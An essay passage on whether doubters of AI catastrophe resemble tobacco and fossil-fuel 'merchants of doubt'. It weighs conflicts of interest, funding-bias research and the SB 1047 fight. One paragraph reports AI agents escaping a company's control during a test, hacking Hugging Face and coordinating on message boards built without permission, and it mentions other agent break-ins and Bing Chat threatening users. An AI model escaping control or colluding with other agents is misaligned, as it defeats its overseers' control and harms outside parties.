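The word "denier" came into use a little earlier, and Roman Yampolskiy dates his first use of "AI risk denier" to a 2015 paper. In 2021, two years before his survey with Ambartsoumean, Yampolskiy alone published a shorter paper, *AI Risk Skepticism*, which gives six explanations for why people doubt the danger. Five of them concern knowledge or habit: some skeptics have no training in the subject, some are experts in building AI but not in its safety, some are professional skeptics who doubt everything, some have not read the literature, and some have met only weak versions of the argument.

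Yampolskiy discusses conflict of interest last. He recalls that tobacco companies assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe, and that oil companies rejected concerns about the climate "despite knowing better". He then turns to AI researchers whose reputation, funding and stock options depend on unobstructed development, and quotes Upton Sinclair on how hard it is to make a man understand something if his salary depends on not understanding it.

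The examples describe two different faults, since Sinclair's man really doesn't understand, while the oil companies understood and said something else. Judge Kessler held the tobacco companies liable for deceit, and self-deception would not have been enough. It is much easier to believe that stock options cloud an AI researcher's judgment than that the researcher is lying, but a person with clouded judgment is not a merchant of doubt in the tobacco sense. Yampolskiy himself calls the skeptics "very smart, ethical human beings". His argument comes closest to the mouthpiece charge, but he makes it against a whole profession and offers no evidence about any member of it. The closest he comes to evidence is an anecdote about a paper on deliberately malevolent AI, which led some senior researchers to contact its authors because they worried about its effect on the field's funding. That fits Baum's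 picture of academics protecting their field better than it fits a company buying opinions.

Yampolskiy's definition of AI risk denial has a similar problem. He adapted it from Wikipedia's article on climate change denial, so a denier is someone whose unwarranted doubt contradicts "the scientific consensus on AI risk". The definition works only if AI has a consensus comparable to the one on climate. The consensus he describes is mainly that of the AI safety community, which people generally join because they already take the danger seriously. He also mentions a panel that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence convened in 2009, before OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic existed. Its members were broadly skeptical of an intelligence explosion and of large-scale loss of control.

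He acknowledges part of the difficulty by reserving "pure denialism" for people who deny that existing systems pose any risk. He calls doubt about superintelligence skepticism, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can yet test such a system. By that standard, most people who doubted AI catastrophe in 2021 were not deniers.

### The "deny and delay playbook"

Casper and colleagues published the fullest version of the comparison in February 2025, while writing about what governments should do when evidence is thin. They first argued that the evidence on AI is skewed to begin with, and then discussed tobacco.

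Companies decide what outsiders learn. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers tend to study harms that are easy to measure. A technology can also work well until it fails. The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and that success helped lead engineers to neglect warnings. A government that acts only on harms already seen would miss this kind of failure.

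The companies that regulation would affect also conduct or fund much of AI research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the twenty organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, one of the field's largest conferences. Casper and colleagues borrow a thought experiment from Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla, who asked readers to imagine tobacco companies funding a huge health policy conference in 2019 and many of its speakers.

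Oreskes and Conway found that in the disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate, manufactured doubt delayed regulation until long after people needed it. Casper and colleagues call this pattern the "deny and delay playbook" and think that calls for "evidence-based AI policy" can have the same result.

Casper and colleagues have a stronger case for delay than for denial. Counting conference papers shows that companies have a large presence in research, but not that any of the papers played down catastrophic risk. In a blog version of the article, they add that industry papers "often paint conveniently rosy picture of AI", and give the example of "safety washing", in which researchers present work as safety research although it does little specifically for safety. Safety washing may well be misleading, but it exaggerates a company's concern about danger, whereas tobacco companies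 paid for research that pointed away from the danger.

The newsletter Transformer described something closer to the old pattern, noting that many of the people who had suddenly begun calling for evidence-based policy also doubted that AI could be catastrophic and opposed SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Their calls could therefore rest on the unstated premise that there is no evidence of catastrophic risk and that policy should ignore the subject until there is. Skeptics are entitled to defend that premise, but they need to give an argument for it.

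### Three quotations with the subject removed

Casper and colleagues' quiz blanks out the subject of each passage. In one passage, a cancer doctor testifying on tobacco in 1965 opposed action without "reasonably positive evidence". In another, the California congresswoman Zoe Lofgren and her colleagues criticized SB 1047 for a "misplaced emphasis on hypothetical risks". In a third, from 1990, Fred Singer called the scientific base for climate action "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time".

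Once the subject is removed, readers can't judge whether the speaker was being reasonable. By 1965 the surgeon general's committee had reported and Cornfield had answered Fisher, so the reasonably positive evidence existed and the doctor was wrong to imply otherwise. Singer was right that uncertainty remained. In its first report, in 1990, the IPCC was certain that a greenhouse effect existed, but it also wrote that observations would probably not detect the human contribution unequivocally for a decade or more. Singer used that uncertainty to argue against acting on what scientists did know. When Lofgren and her colleagues wrote, no AI system had caused mass casualties, and the case for the bill rested on laboratory tests and on reasoning about future models.

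The same words would also fit people who turned out to be right. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came. Anyone who said at the time that the evidence was too uncertain for drastic action would look wise today.

A request for more evidence is only a weak clue that the speaker is a paid doubter. Suppose that ten paid doubters and ten honest ones speak about a risk, and that nine of the paid ones and eight of the honest ones ask for more evidence. Nine of the 17 people who ask are paid, so hearing the request raises the chance that the speaker is paid from 50 per cent to about 53. These numbers are invented, but the result will be similar whenever honest people make the request nearly as often as dishonest ones, and honest scientists make it all the time.

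The quiz doesn't establish motives in the older cases either. Casper and colleagues introduce the older speakers as "merchants of doubt for the tobacco and fossil fuel industries", but they don't name the cancer doctor or show that a tobacco company was paying. Oreskes and Conway thought political conviction motivated Singer more than money did. A few pages before the quiz, Casper and colleagues warn readers against "jumping to conclusions from quotes out of context", though the quiz somewhat encourages readers to do that.

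Their article ends with S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who later turned against the company's campaign. He wrote that demanding scientific proof is "usually the first reaction of the guilty". But even if nearly all guilty companies demand proof, it doesn't follow that most people who demand proof are guilty, just as most people who ask for a lawyer are not criminals.

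One fair point in the quiz is that asking for more evidence is not an argument until the speaker explains what evidence would be enough and who will collect it. That supports the charge of delay but not the charge that anyone is a mouthpiece.

### Five authors and their companies

The article Casper and colleagues single out, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024), is dated 24 September 2024, five days before Newsom's veto. It left out the company ties of five authors: Fei-Fei Li (World Labs), Joelle Pineau (Meta), Gaël Varoquaux (:probabl), Ion Stoica (Databricks and Anyscale) and Percy Liang (Together AI).

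The note that the authors added that October named nobody, so it was a poor substitute for such a list. But Casper and colleagues also call the ties "conveniently hidden", which suggests that they were hidden on purpose, and offer no evidence of that. Pineau's role running AI research at Meta was public, and a reader could have found the other companies with a quick search. Jean Boddewyn's readers had no such way to discover that a tobacco company had ghost-written the report with his name on it.

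The article's message doesn't look much like the tobacco industry's. Bommasani and colleagues wanted researchers to study extreme risks. They expected much more powerful and risky models in the near future and asked for an early warning system to detect dangerous capabilities "as soon as possible". They also wanted companies to share more about their models, including test results and incidents such as theft, whereas the Tobacco Industry Research Committee probably wouldn't have asked cigarette companies to publish their own laboratories' findings.

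Casper and colleagues reply that such proposals commit nobody to anything. The article mentions a registry and incident reporting but gives regulators no particular role in them. They call its four milestones, such as a taxonomy of risks, "unworkably vague", and existing research had arguably already met the first. The text partly supports this criticism. Bommasani and colleagues write that a registry "might improve transparency" and that how much companies should disclose needs further study. Whatever they intended, a legislator looking for a reason to vote against SB 1047 could have found one here. The delay charge therefore has some force against this article, but the mouthpiece charge has almost none, because nobody has shown that any of the five changed position when a company hired them or privately believed something else.

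In July 2025 the journal *Science* published a revised version, with three more authors and a proper disclosure note. The note lists Li's, Stoica's and Liang's companies, but none for Varoquaux or for Pineau, who had left Meta that spring. It also lists ties that Casper and colleagues had not mentioned, though some may be newer than the original article: Sanjeev Arora worked part-time at Meta, Yejin Choi was a consultant to the chip company Nvidia, and Sanmi Koyejo and Dawn Song were at Virtue AI. At least eight of the twenty authors now reported a company tie. These companies' interests differ. Virtue AI, for example, sells tools for testing and securing AI systems, and would probably gain from stricter rules. About half of the original seventeen authors have no AI company in either the note or Casper and colleagues' list, and they signed the same text.

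The authors also dropped the sentence asking for a "high evidentiary standard" and now recommended that policymakers require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices, especially to the public. They warned that tobacco companies had exploited inconclusive studies and that fossil fuel companies had misled the public, and they cited Casper and colleagues on how people can misuse evidence-based policy.

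That is the nearest thing to a reply, as Bommasani and colleagues do not appear to have answered the conflict-of-interest charge point by point. It is unclear how much the criticism caused the changes, because the two groups were already talking. Casper and colleagues thank Bommasani and Song for discussions, and Casper and Bommasani both helped write the 2025 edition of Bengio's international safety report. Still, Bommasani and colleagues moved towards what their critics wanted within ten months, whereas the tobacco companies repeated "not proven" for 45 years.

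Newsom, meanwhile, had asked Li and two other academics to lead a study of how California should regulate the most capable models. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), cites Casper and colleagues' article. People who had called for more evidence were evidently reading the case against their position, though citing the article doesn't mean they endorsed it.

### What Oreskes herself says

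Naomi Oreskes discussed AI in March 2025 on Your Undivided Attention, a podcast from the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns about the harms of technology. The subtitle of the episode, *Weaponizing Uncertainty* (2025), described technology companies as "recycling Big Tobacco's playbook", but Oreskes herself was more careful.

One of the hosts, Tristan Harris, put the accusation to Oreskes directly. He said that after employees left OpenAI with safety concerns, the company replied that it believed in a science-based approach to AI risk, which made the people who had left sound like believers in science fiction. Oreskes answered that calls for a scientific approach make her a little nervous because they can be an excuse to delay regulation, but that she would need to know who was making the call and what they meant by it. She did not say that OpenAI was manufacturing doubt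 or call anyone skeptical of catastrophic risk a merchant of doubt.

Oreskes agreed with Harris that AI's risks and possible rewards are both huge. It reminded her of the chemical industry, which made much of modern life possible but also left people living in what she called "a chemical soup", partly because companies such as DuPont resisted regulation and held back what they knew. On specific harms from AI, she talked about people losing their jobs and suggested consulting psychologists who study children. She did not take up loss of control, which Harris had raised. She was therefore warning about companies resisting regulation, which places her remarks with the delay charge. Her warning applies to present and near-term harms at least as much as to catastrophe.

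She proposes a moderate remedy in which governments start with the least regulation they think will work, set dates for reviewing the evidence, and then tighten or loosen the rules. She takes this approach from the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. For AI, she suggested a safety commission with a ten-year term that Congress could renew. The Center for Humane Technology later corrected her on a related point, noting that some US statutes have had expiry dates but no federal agency has. Many people who doubt that catastrophe is near could accept such a scheme, because it doesn't require anyone to settle first whether they are right.

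Oreskes also said that she and Conway first became suspicious of the physicists Seitz and Singer because they were commenting on sciences far from their own and raising their questions in business newspapers and magazines instead of at scientific meetings. Neither sign is much help with AI. LeCun, Mitchell and Song are computer scientists talking about computer science, and people who warn of catastrophe use newspapers and podcasts as readily as people who doubt it. A third sign is more useful. Oreskes said merchants of doubt want the public to think that unless the science is completely certain, nobody knows anything and nobody can act. A skeptic who names the evidence that would justify a law is not making that argument.

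AI does not seem to be central to Naomi Oreskes's own work on corporate influence. In a June 2026 Scientific American interview titled *Naomi Oreskes*, she talked about threats to the integrity of science and mentioned her research on corruption related to the weedkiller glyphosate, but she didn't mention AI.

### Other uses in 2026

People now use the tobacco comparison for accusations that have little to do with catastrophic risk. In February, the cognitive scientist Olivia Guest wrote in *We've been here before!* (2026) that AI companies, like many companies before them, lie to sell products, and illustrated the point with a 1969 cigarette advertisement. Guest argues that the companies are "knowingly" misleading the public, and that people are prone to myths about machines that seem to think. This complaint about sales talk fits better with doubt that very capable AI is possible than with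 fear of it, and a skeptic of catastrophe could also make it. None of the three charges against skeptics applies here, because Guest isn't accusing skeptics.

In September *The Nation*, a left-wing American magazine, used Yampolskiy's old word, "denier," in the headline of a piece by the journalist David Futrelle. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) opens with incidents rather than with money. In July OpenAI reported that some of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped the company's control during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Independent researchers later found that about 1,200 agents had coordinated the attack on message boards they had built without permission. The word "denier" carries moral weight from the climate dispute, but Futrelle uses these incidents to argue that the evidence has become too strong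 to dismiss, an argument that does not depend on who pays the skeptics.

The incidents also bear on the comparison because they show how AI companies handle damaging knowledge. Tobacco companies kept Rodgman's findings to themselves for decades. OpenAI itself disclosed the Hugging Face attack and brought in the independent researchers, and Anthropic and Meta came forward about break-ins by their own agents. But OpenAI acknowledged an attack on a German wiki only after Reuters had reported it, and Futrelle writes that by mid-September the company had still not confirmed several other attacks that outside researchers alleged.

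## What a financial interest shows about a claim

Accusations about money in the AI debate usually rely on a short piece of reasoning, which starts with a speaker's interests and ends with a verdict on what the speaker said. Written out in full, it goes like this:

1. The speaker gains if people think the risk is low.
2. People who would gain tend to say that the risk is low whether or not it is.
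3. So the speaker's statement is weak evidence that the risk is low.
4. So the speaker is wrong, and the risk is not low.

Few people would defend the last line if they saw it written down. It usually goes unstated, when somebody mentions a skeptic's shares or employer and then treats the skeptic's point as answered. But it doesn't follow from the lines above it. An umbrella seller's forecast of rain is a poor guide to the weather, but that is no reason to expect sunshine. A listener who disregards the forecast should believe whatever they believed before hearing it.

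If both premises are true, it follows that the statement is weak evidence, but either could be false. An investor in a company that sells security tools for AI may do better if the public is worried. A professor with a permanent post and a small consulting fee may have more to lose from looking foolish than from losing the fee. The premise about how people behave is a generalisation that holds much more strongly in some fields than in others.

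### Testimony and argument

A financial interest is a reason to give less weight to testimony, meaning a statement that listeners accept because of who makes it, but it doesn't count in the same way against an argument whose steps they can check. Jerome Cornfield's arithmetic on smoking and hidden traits would have been just as good if a cigarette company had paid for it. Ronald Fisher's consulting work for the tobacco industry was a reason to trust his opinion less, but other researchers still had to answer his idea about inherited traits.

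Testimony and argument are hard to separate in practice. A company researcher who says that an unreleased model can't do anything dangerous is giving testimony, because outsiders can't test the model. A researcher who argues that intelligence doesn't bring a desire for power with it is offering an argument, but also selects the examples, and a listener who doesn't know the field can't tell what the researcher left out. Furman makes a similar point about economics in *The Fight against Doubt*, a review of a 2018 book of the same name. A consumer price index depends on how much weight economists give to different kinds of household, and noticing that this weighting is a choice takes a fair knowledge of economics.

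Most listeners, then, rely partly on the speaker's word when they judge a technical argument. If the speaker has a conflict of interest, listeners have a good reason to ask whether someone without that interest has checked the argument.

### How far to discount a statement

To see how the discount works, suppose a listener thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a risk is low, and then hears an expert say it is low. How much the listener should change that estimate depends on how often such an expert would say this if the risk were low, and how often if it were high.

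| Speaker | Chance of saying "low" if the risk is low | Chance of saying "low" if the risk is high | Listener's new belief that the risk is low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent expert | 0.8 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Expert with a conflict of interest | 0.9 | 0.6 | 60% |
| Mouthpiece | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence. When the listener starts at 50 per cent, the formula divides the first chance by the sum of the two. For the expert with a conflict of interest, this gives 0.9 divided by 1.5, or 60 per cent. The mouthpiece would say "low" either way, so the listener learns nothing and stays at 50 per cent.

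A financial interest therefore weakens the effect of a statement but doesn't reverse it. To push the listener below 50 per cent, a speaker would have to say "low" more often when the risk was high than when it was low. A company that hired doubters only after its own scientists had found a hazard would come close to that. But other companies hire doubters because a new rule would be expensive, whether or not the hazard is real, and an outsider can't tell which kind a company is without seeing its files.

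A listener's conclusion also depends on what they believed beforehand, so two people who agree on how far to discount a speaker can still disagree about the risk. Someone who starts out thinking there is only a 10 per cent chance that the risk is low should raise that to 31 per cent after hearing the independent expert, or to 14 per cent after hearing the conflicted one.

The number of people making a claim can also mislead. If three experts with conflicts of interest each reached their view separately, their statements together would move a listener from 50 per cent to 77. If all three were repeating one employer's line, the second and third statements would add nothing, and the listener should stop at 60. Ten employees of one company who dismiss a danger may therefore provide little more evidence than one of them would, while ten people with ten different conflicts could provide quite a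 lot.

It is hard to know what number should replace the invented 0.6. Researchers have tried hardest to measure it in medicine.

### What funding does to published research

The most extreme figures come from tobacco research. *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) covers 106 review articles published between 1980 and 1995. Two trained assessors graded the quality of each article without knowing who had written it or what Barnes and Bero were testing. An author counted as affiliated with the tobacco industry if they were known to have taken its money or joined activities it sponsored.

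Thirty-nine of the reviews concluded that passive smoking was harmless, and affiliated authors wrote 29 of them. Affiliated authors wrote 31 reviews in total, so 94 per cent of their reviews found no harm, compared with 13 per cent of the others. When Barnes and Bero accounted for each article's quality, topic, year and peer-review status, only affiliation predicted its conclusion. The odds of finding no harm were about 88 times as high for affiliated authors. This estimate is very imprecise, with a plausible range from 16 to 477, largely because so few affiliated authors' reviews found harm.

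These figures can replace some of the invented ones. Passive smoking is harmful, so the 94 per cent measures how often affiliated reviews wrongly concluded that it was harmless. If it had been harmless, the figure could have been at most 100 per cent. A reader who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that passive smoking was harmless should therefore have moved to at most 52 per cent after reading that an affiliated author had found no harm. As a group, these authors were very close to being mouthpieces. But ten reviews by people with no known tie to the industry made the same mistake, so money was not its only cause.

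The effect in drug research is far smaller. Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) by Lundh, Bero and three colleagues. The review combines 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

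A Cochrane review found that sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 60 out of 100 independent trials found that a drug worked, about 76 out of 100 sponsored ones would. The review rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. Only four papers covered whether sponsored studies also play down side effects, and their results were too uncertain to tell.

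The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most of the standard checks, such as whether patients dropped out, and they were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who was getting which treatment. Lundh and colleagues infer that the standard checks miss some bias. Another possible explanation is that companies mostly pay for trials of drugs that already look promising, which would produce more good results without any bias. This probably accounts for some of the difference, but it is a poor explanation for their finding that the written conclusions of sponsored studies matched the studies' results less often.

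The more recent *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found a similar pattern in 409 prominent trials with at least some industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor's product in 92 per cent of trials funded only by industry and 80 per cent of those with mixed funding. Because the comparison includes no trials without industry funding, it probably understates the effect of that funding.

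A study can pass every standard check and still be almost certain to give the answer its sponsor wants. Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, describe research on bisphenol A, a chemical that resembles the hormone oestrogen. Ninety per cent of government-funded studies of low doses linked it to ill effects, but no industry-funded study did. Some of the industry studies used a strain of rat that barely responds to oestrogen. Miller, in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, gives an even plainer case from 2001. An industry researcher fed ladybirds on corn genetically modified to contain an insecticide, and after eight days nearly all were dead. In the next experiment the researcher stopped recording after seven days and declared the corn safe.

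Publicly doubting AI catastrophe is more like writing a review article than running a drug trial. The speaker weighs mixed evidence without a fixed protocol to limit their judgment, so a financial interest could strongly influence their conclusion. But the industry ties in Barnes and Bero's sample were to an industry that had spent decades seeking out friendly scientists. Their figures are also so informative only because epidemiologists have settled whether passive smoking is harmful. Until somebody knows the right answer about AI, any equivalent figure for AI skeptics will be a guess.

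### How honest research can mislead

None of these studies show whether money changed anyone's mind. The figures would look the same if a company had funded only people who already agreed with it, and such funding could mislead the public even if every researcher was honest.

Suppose 30 of 100 honest experts doubt that a risk is serious, and a company pays for publicity that lets ten of the doubters speak three times each while everyone else speaks once. Doubters then make 50 of the 120 statements, or 42 per cent. The listener should count each expert once, which means finding out what those who get less publicity think. There is no reason to distrust the ten, because each is as reliable as before.

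Amplification can do much more than make a view's supporters seem more numerous. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, built a computer model of what the tobacco companies did. Their simulated scientists choose between two options, such as two medical treatments. Everyone knows that treatment A works half the time. Treatment B works slightly more often, say 55 per cent of the time, but at the start nobody knows whether it is better or worse than A. In each round, the scientists who lean towards B try it on a number of patients. All the scientists then update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with. The model also includes policy makers, who do no research. They start out leaning towards A and update in the same way, using the results they hear from some of the scientists.

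Then a propagandist arrives who wants the policy makers to choose A. Each round, the propagandist passes on only the scientists' trials in which B happened to do badly, without making anything up.

If each scientist tries B on ten patients, B will fail more often than it works in about 26 per cent of trials, by chance alone. With twenty scientists testing B, the propagandist would find about five such trials every round.

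In many of the simulations, every scientist became more than 99 per cent sure that B was better while the policy makers became almost certain that it was worse. Without the propagandist, the policy makers lagged a little behind the scientists and ended up close to the truth.

Policy makers did better when they listened to more scientists and when B was much better than A. Larger trials also protected them, because the share of misleading results falls to about 13 per cent with 100 patients in each trial and to below one in a thousand with 1,000. Policy makers often did worse when there were more scientists in total, because they still listened to only a few while the propagandist had more misleading results to choose from.

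Weatherall and colleagues found that long debates could also help the propagandist and harm the public. If the results the propagandist selected already outweighed the honest reports, each further round of debate pushed policy makers further from the truth. In earlier models, slow agreement was often good for scientists because it kept them from settling too soon on a wrong answer.

In a second version, the propagandist had a research budget, ran trials exactly as the scientists did, and published only those that went against B. The best tactic was to make the trials as small as possible. A single trial of 1,000 patients would almost certainly favor B, leaving nothing to publish. If the propagandist instead ran 1,000 trials of one patient each, B would fail in about 450, and those could be published. Even so, passing on other people's results was often more effective than producing new ones,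 particularly when many scientists were working on a hard problem. It is also cheaper and harder to detect.

A well-meaning journalist can have a similar but milder effect. When Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a reporter who gave one result for each side in every round, the policy makers still moved towards the truth, but much more slowly than if the reporter had picked two results at random. Newspapers did something similar in 1959 when they printed the tobacco industry's replies beside Surgeon General Burney's conclusion.

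The model's policy makers take every result at face value, even from a source that reports only results unfavorable to B. They also count some results twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, the propagandist had less influence, but the overall pattern was similar. Weatherall and colleagues accept that a model can't prove that the propagandist's method is what delayed action on smoking. The model does show that the method can work on people who reason carefully about all the evidence they see, if someone else selects that evidence.

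A source's record can be more revealing than its funding. In *The problem of intransigently biased agents*, Holman and Bruner (2015) modelled a research community with one member whose results were always skewed and who never gave way. That member alone stopped the honest scientists from ever settling on the truth. One remedy Holman and Bruner tried was to let scientists choose whom to trust. Without knowing who was paying whom, a scientist could notice that one colleague's results kept differing from everybody else's. This was easier when studies were large, because chance could not explain the gap.

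That remedy wouldn't help if companies funded honest researchers whose methods already favored their products. Holman and Bruner described this in a later paper, *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, using the history of a class of heart drugs. Some researchers tested whether the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which doctors took to be a sign of danger. Others counted deaths. Companies paid for the heartbeat studies, in which the drugs did very well. Studies that counted deaths later found that the drugs made patients substantially more likely to die. The researchers who measured heartbeats had good reasons for doing so and may never have changed anything they wrote to please a sponsor. But the money let them publish more and train more students, so their method spread.

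Holman and Bruner argue that independent funding, the obvious remedy for the bias, can make it worse if there are no further restrictions. The likely reason is that a neutral funder who rewards a strong publication record will often pick researchers whom company money has already made productive.

Sponsors can also influence which questions researchers study. By 1950 the sugar industry knew that its product damaged teeth, and its research foundation's stated aim was to control tooth decay "by methods other than restricting carbohydrate intake". It helped to pay for work on a vaccine and on an enzyme to break up plaque. In 1969, when a US government institute was planning a national programme against tooth decay, eight of the nine members of its steering committee also sat on a panel that the industry had convened. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* compares the industry's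 submission with the institute's call for research line by line, and finds that 78 per cent of the submission went into the call. Research into which foods do most harm to teeth could have hurt sugar sales, and it was missing from the priorities. None of this required anyone to deny that sugar causes decay. The comparison relies on one collection of industry papers, and the people involved were no longer available to give their accounts.

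An accuser who can't show that any AI skeptic is dishonest may therefore still have a case against whoever chooses which people to fund and quote. The same method would work for a donor who wanted to frighten the public and paid to publicise only the most alarming laboratory tests. The models don't fully fit AI, because much of the evidence about catastrophe consists of arguments and forecasts, and there is no large pool of repeated trials in which chance results would eventually cancel out.

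### When dissent does harm

A speaker's motive is hard to establish, but there may be another way to tell harmful dissent from useful dissent. Biddle and Leuschner look for one, starting with a case that seems easy. In 2007 the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that tends to oppose regulation, offered $10,000 to scientists whose work contradicted the latest report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

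They think something was wrong with the offer, but they reject the usual explanations. One is that it rewarded only a particular result. But scientists routinely look for particular results, because an established theory predicts how an experiment should come out. Another is that the offer served a political and economic agenda. But as the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued, a desire for fame or money can be good for a field, since it spreads people across more lines of research than pure curiosity would. Research by someone who cared only about money or politics, and not at all about the truth, would be a problem, but it is extremely hard to show that any actual scientist is like this, and some climate skeptics plainly believe what they say.

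Biddle and Leuschner therefore turn to the research itself and to who would suffer if it were wrong. On their account, dissent from a hypothesis holds back knowledge if all four of these conditions are met:

- Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences.
- The dissenting research breaks the established standards of its field.
- The research avoids mistakes that would hurt producers by accepting more mistakes that would hurt the public.
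- The two kinds of mistake fall largely on different people.

The list is based on the idea that the amount of evidence people should demand depends on the consequences of being wrong. In an example from the philosopher Richard Rudner, a manufacturer needs to be much surer that a drug has no serious side effects than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. The bisphenol studies meet the conditions rather well. Toxicologists recognised a rule that test animals should be sensitive to the kind of chemical under study, and the choice of rat broke that rule in a way that protected the manufacturers.

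Biddle and Leuschner use the history of the "hockey stick" to explain why such research holds back science, instead of just being bad science. The hockey stick is a graph by Michael Mann and two colleagues that shows a sharp rise in temperatures in the twentieth century. Two critics, neither of them a climate scientist, published objections to it that Biddle and Leuschner consider deeply flawed. A newspaper took up the story, and in 2005 a US congressman, Joe Barton, wrote to Mann demanding his computer code, lists of his funding and a detailed account of his work. Mann had to find a lawyer and lost much research time. An equally poor paper attacking Einstein's theory of relativity would have bothered nobody, because no powerful group stood to gain from it.

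*On Epistemically Detrimental Dissent* (2016) goes further and drops motives and severe consequences from the definition of harmful dissent. Both may make such dissent more likely, but on this view it results from skewed research combined with an effective way of spreading that research.

Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann think it is a mistake to look for a test for bad dissent. They argued in *Who's Afraid of Dissent?* (2014) that treating dissent as an obstacle to policy is "both misguided and dangerous", and they develop the case in the book that Furman reviews. They say any rule strict enough to exclude bad dissenters will also exclude useful people. A ban on views backed by a financial interest would have excluded Paul Offit, a leading defender of vaccine safety who has investments in the vaccine industry, and Rajendra Pachauri, who chaired the climate panel and had a stake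 in alternative energy.

Miller explains that they also object to Biddle and Leuschner's specific conditions. People who deny that HIV causes AIDS, or that childhood vaccines are safe, do great harm while opposing the interests of drug companies, so the conditions about producers don't cover them. This is a gap in the list more than a refutation of it, because Biddle and Leuschner never claimed that it covered every case. The objection about standards is more serious, because scientists often disagree about whether anyone has broken a rule, and one group may discard as noise what another regards as the signal. The fight over Mann's graph was about a similar disagreement.

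De Melo-Martín and Intemann would rather work on increasing trust in scientists. Their main example is Thabo Mbeki, who as president of South Africa suspected mainstream AIDS researchers of racism and turned to fringe scientists for advice. The result was 330,000 avoidable deaths. According to Furman, they think the fringe scientists would have been irrelevant if Mbeki had trusted the mainstream ones. That may be so, but Mbeki also needed advisers with scientific credentials, which the fringe scientists had.

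Nash (2018), in *In defense of "targeting" some dissent about science*, replies that leaving dissent alone can also be dangerous, and that relying on public education has its own risks. The case for targeting dissent depends on what the targeting involves. Publishing the fact that a tobacco company paid for a report lets readers judge it, whereas refusing to print or fund the report takes that decision away from them. De Melo-Martín and Intemann's worry about losing useful critics applies mainly to such refusals. Offit and Pachauri could have kept working with their investments made public.

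Miller notes that Oreskes treats a conflict of interest combined with bad faith as a mark of illegitimate dissent, but accepts that industry-funded science can be valuable if the researchers disclose their interests and other scientists examine the work critically. Miller objects that, on this view, the critical examination alone determines whether the science is valuable.

Miller's version keeps the concern about unfair risks but replaces "established standards" with something looser. Dissent is illegitimate if it came from an illegitimate political process, such as massive lobbying, if it would distribute risks unfairly, or if it sets a standard of evidence that makes certain results nearly impossible to get. The experiment that stopped a day before the ladybirds died set such a standard. Miller recognizes that the fairness condition can be hard to apply. AIDS deniers claimed that the treatments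 were causing the illness, so each side could accuse the other of endangering patients. In such cases, Miller says, people should go with the side whose view is more likely to rest on knowledge. That is sensible, but it requires settling the scientific question first.

The same difficulty arises with AI. Wrongly dismissing a real danger of catastrophe would have severe consequences. It is less clear that they would fall on people other than those who profited, since a disaster on that scale would kill the shareholders too, although only they would have collected the profits beforehand. Some opponents of new rules say the rules would do harm by handing control of the technology to a few large companies, so both sides claim to be protecting the public.

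The condition about standards is the hardest to apply. Toxicologists agree on what kind of rat to use, but nobody has an agreed procedure for estimating the chance that a future AI system will escape human control. A researcher who puts it at 1 per cent and another who puts it at 20 per cent may both be working as carefully as their fields require. Biddle and Leuschner's test therefore can't be used to fault someone merely for doubting AI catastrophe. It could still be used to fault a particular piece of research, such as a company's safety test that ended just before the dangerous behaviour usually appears.

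## Industry money in AI politics

A company can oppose a law without claiming that its product is safe, by arguing that the law is badly drafted, will eliminate jobs or will help a rival country. Tobacco and oil companies used such arguments too, but people call them merchants of doubt because of what they said about the hazard itself. AI companies and their investors have run organised and expensive political campaigns since 2024. These campaigns mostly made ordinary arguments against regulation, and many of their election advertisements did not mention AI.

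### The fight over SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In its final form, the bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or damage of at least $500 million.

Andreessen Horowitz was among the loudest opponents of the bill, along with Meta, Google, OpenAI, the start-up incubator Y Combinator and several trade groups. Meta argued that the bill would discourage companies from releasing open models, which anyone can download and alter, because a developer might be liable for what strangers did with them. Andreessen Horowitz said this would hurt start-ups that build on such models, and that lawmakers should regulate harmful uses instead of the technology. OpenAI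 wanted Congress, not California, to write such rules.

Some opponents also made wrong or exaggerated claims about the bill. One was that developers could go to prison for failing to foresee a disaster. An early version did require developers to certify certain facts under penalty of perjury, but perjury means lying deliberately, so an honest mistake would not have been a crime. Wiener complained about this claim in a letter to Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator in July 2024, and legislators removed the criminal penalty in August. Another claim was that the bill would crush small companies, although very few models had cost close to $100 million to train.

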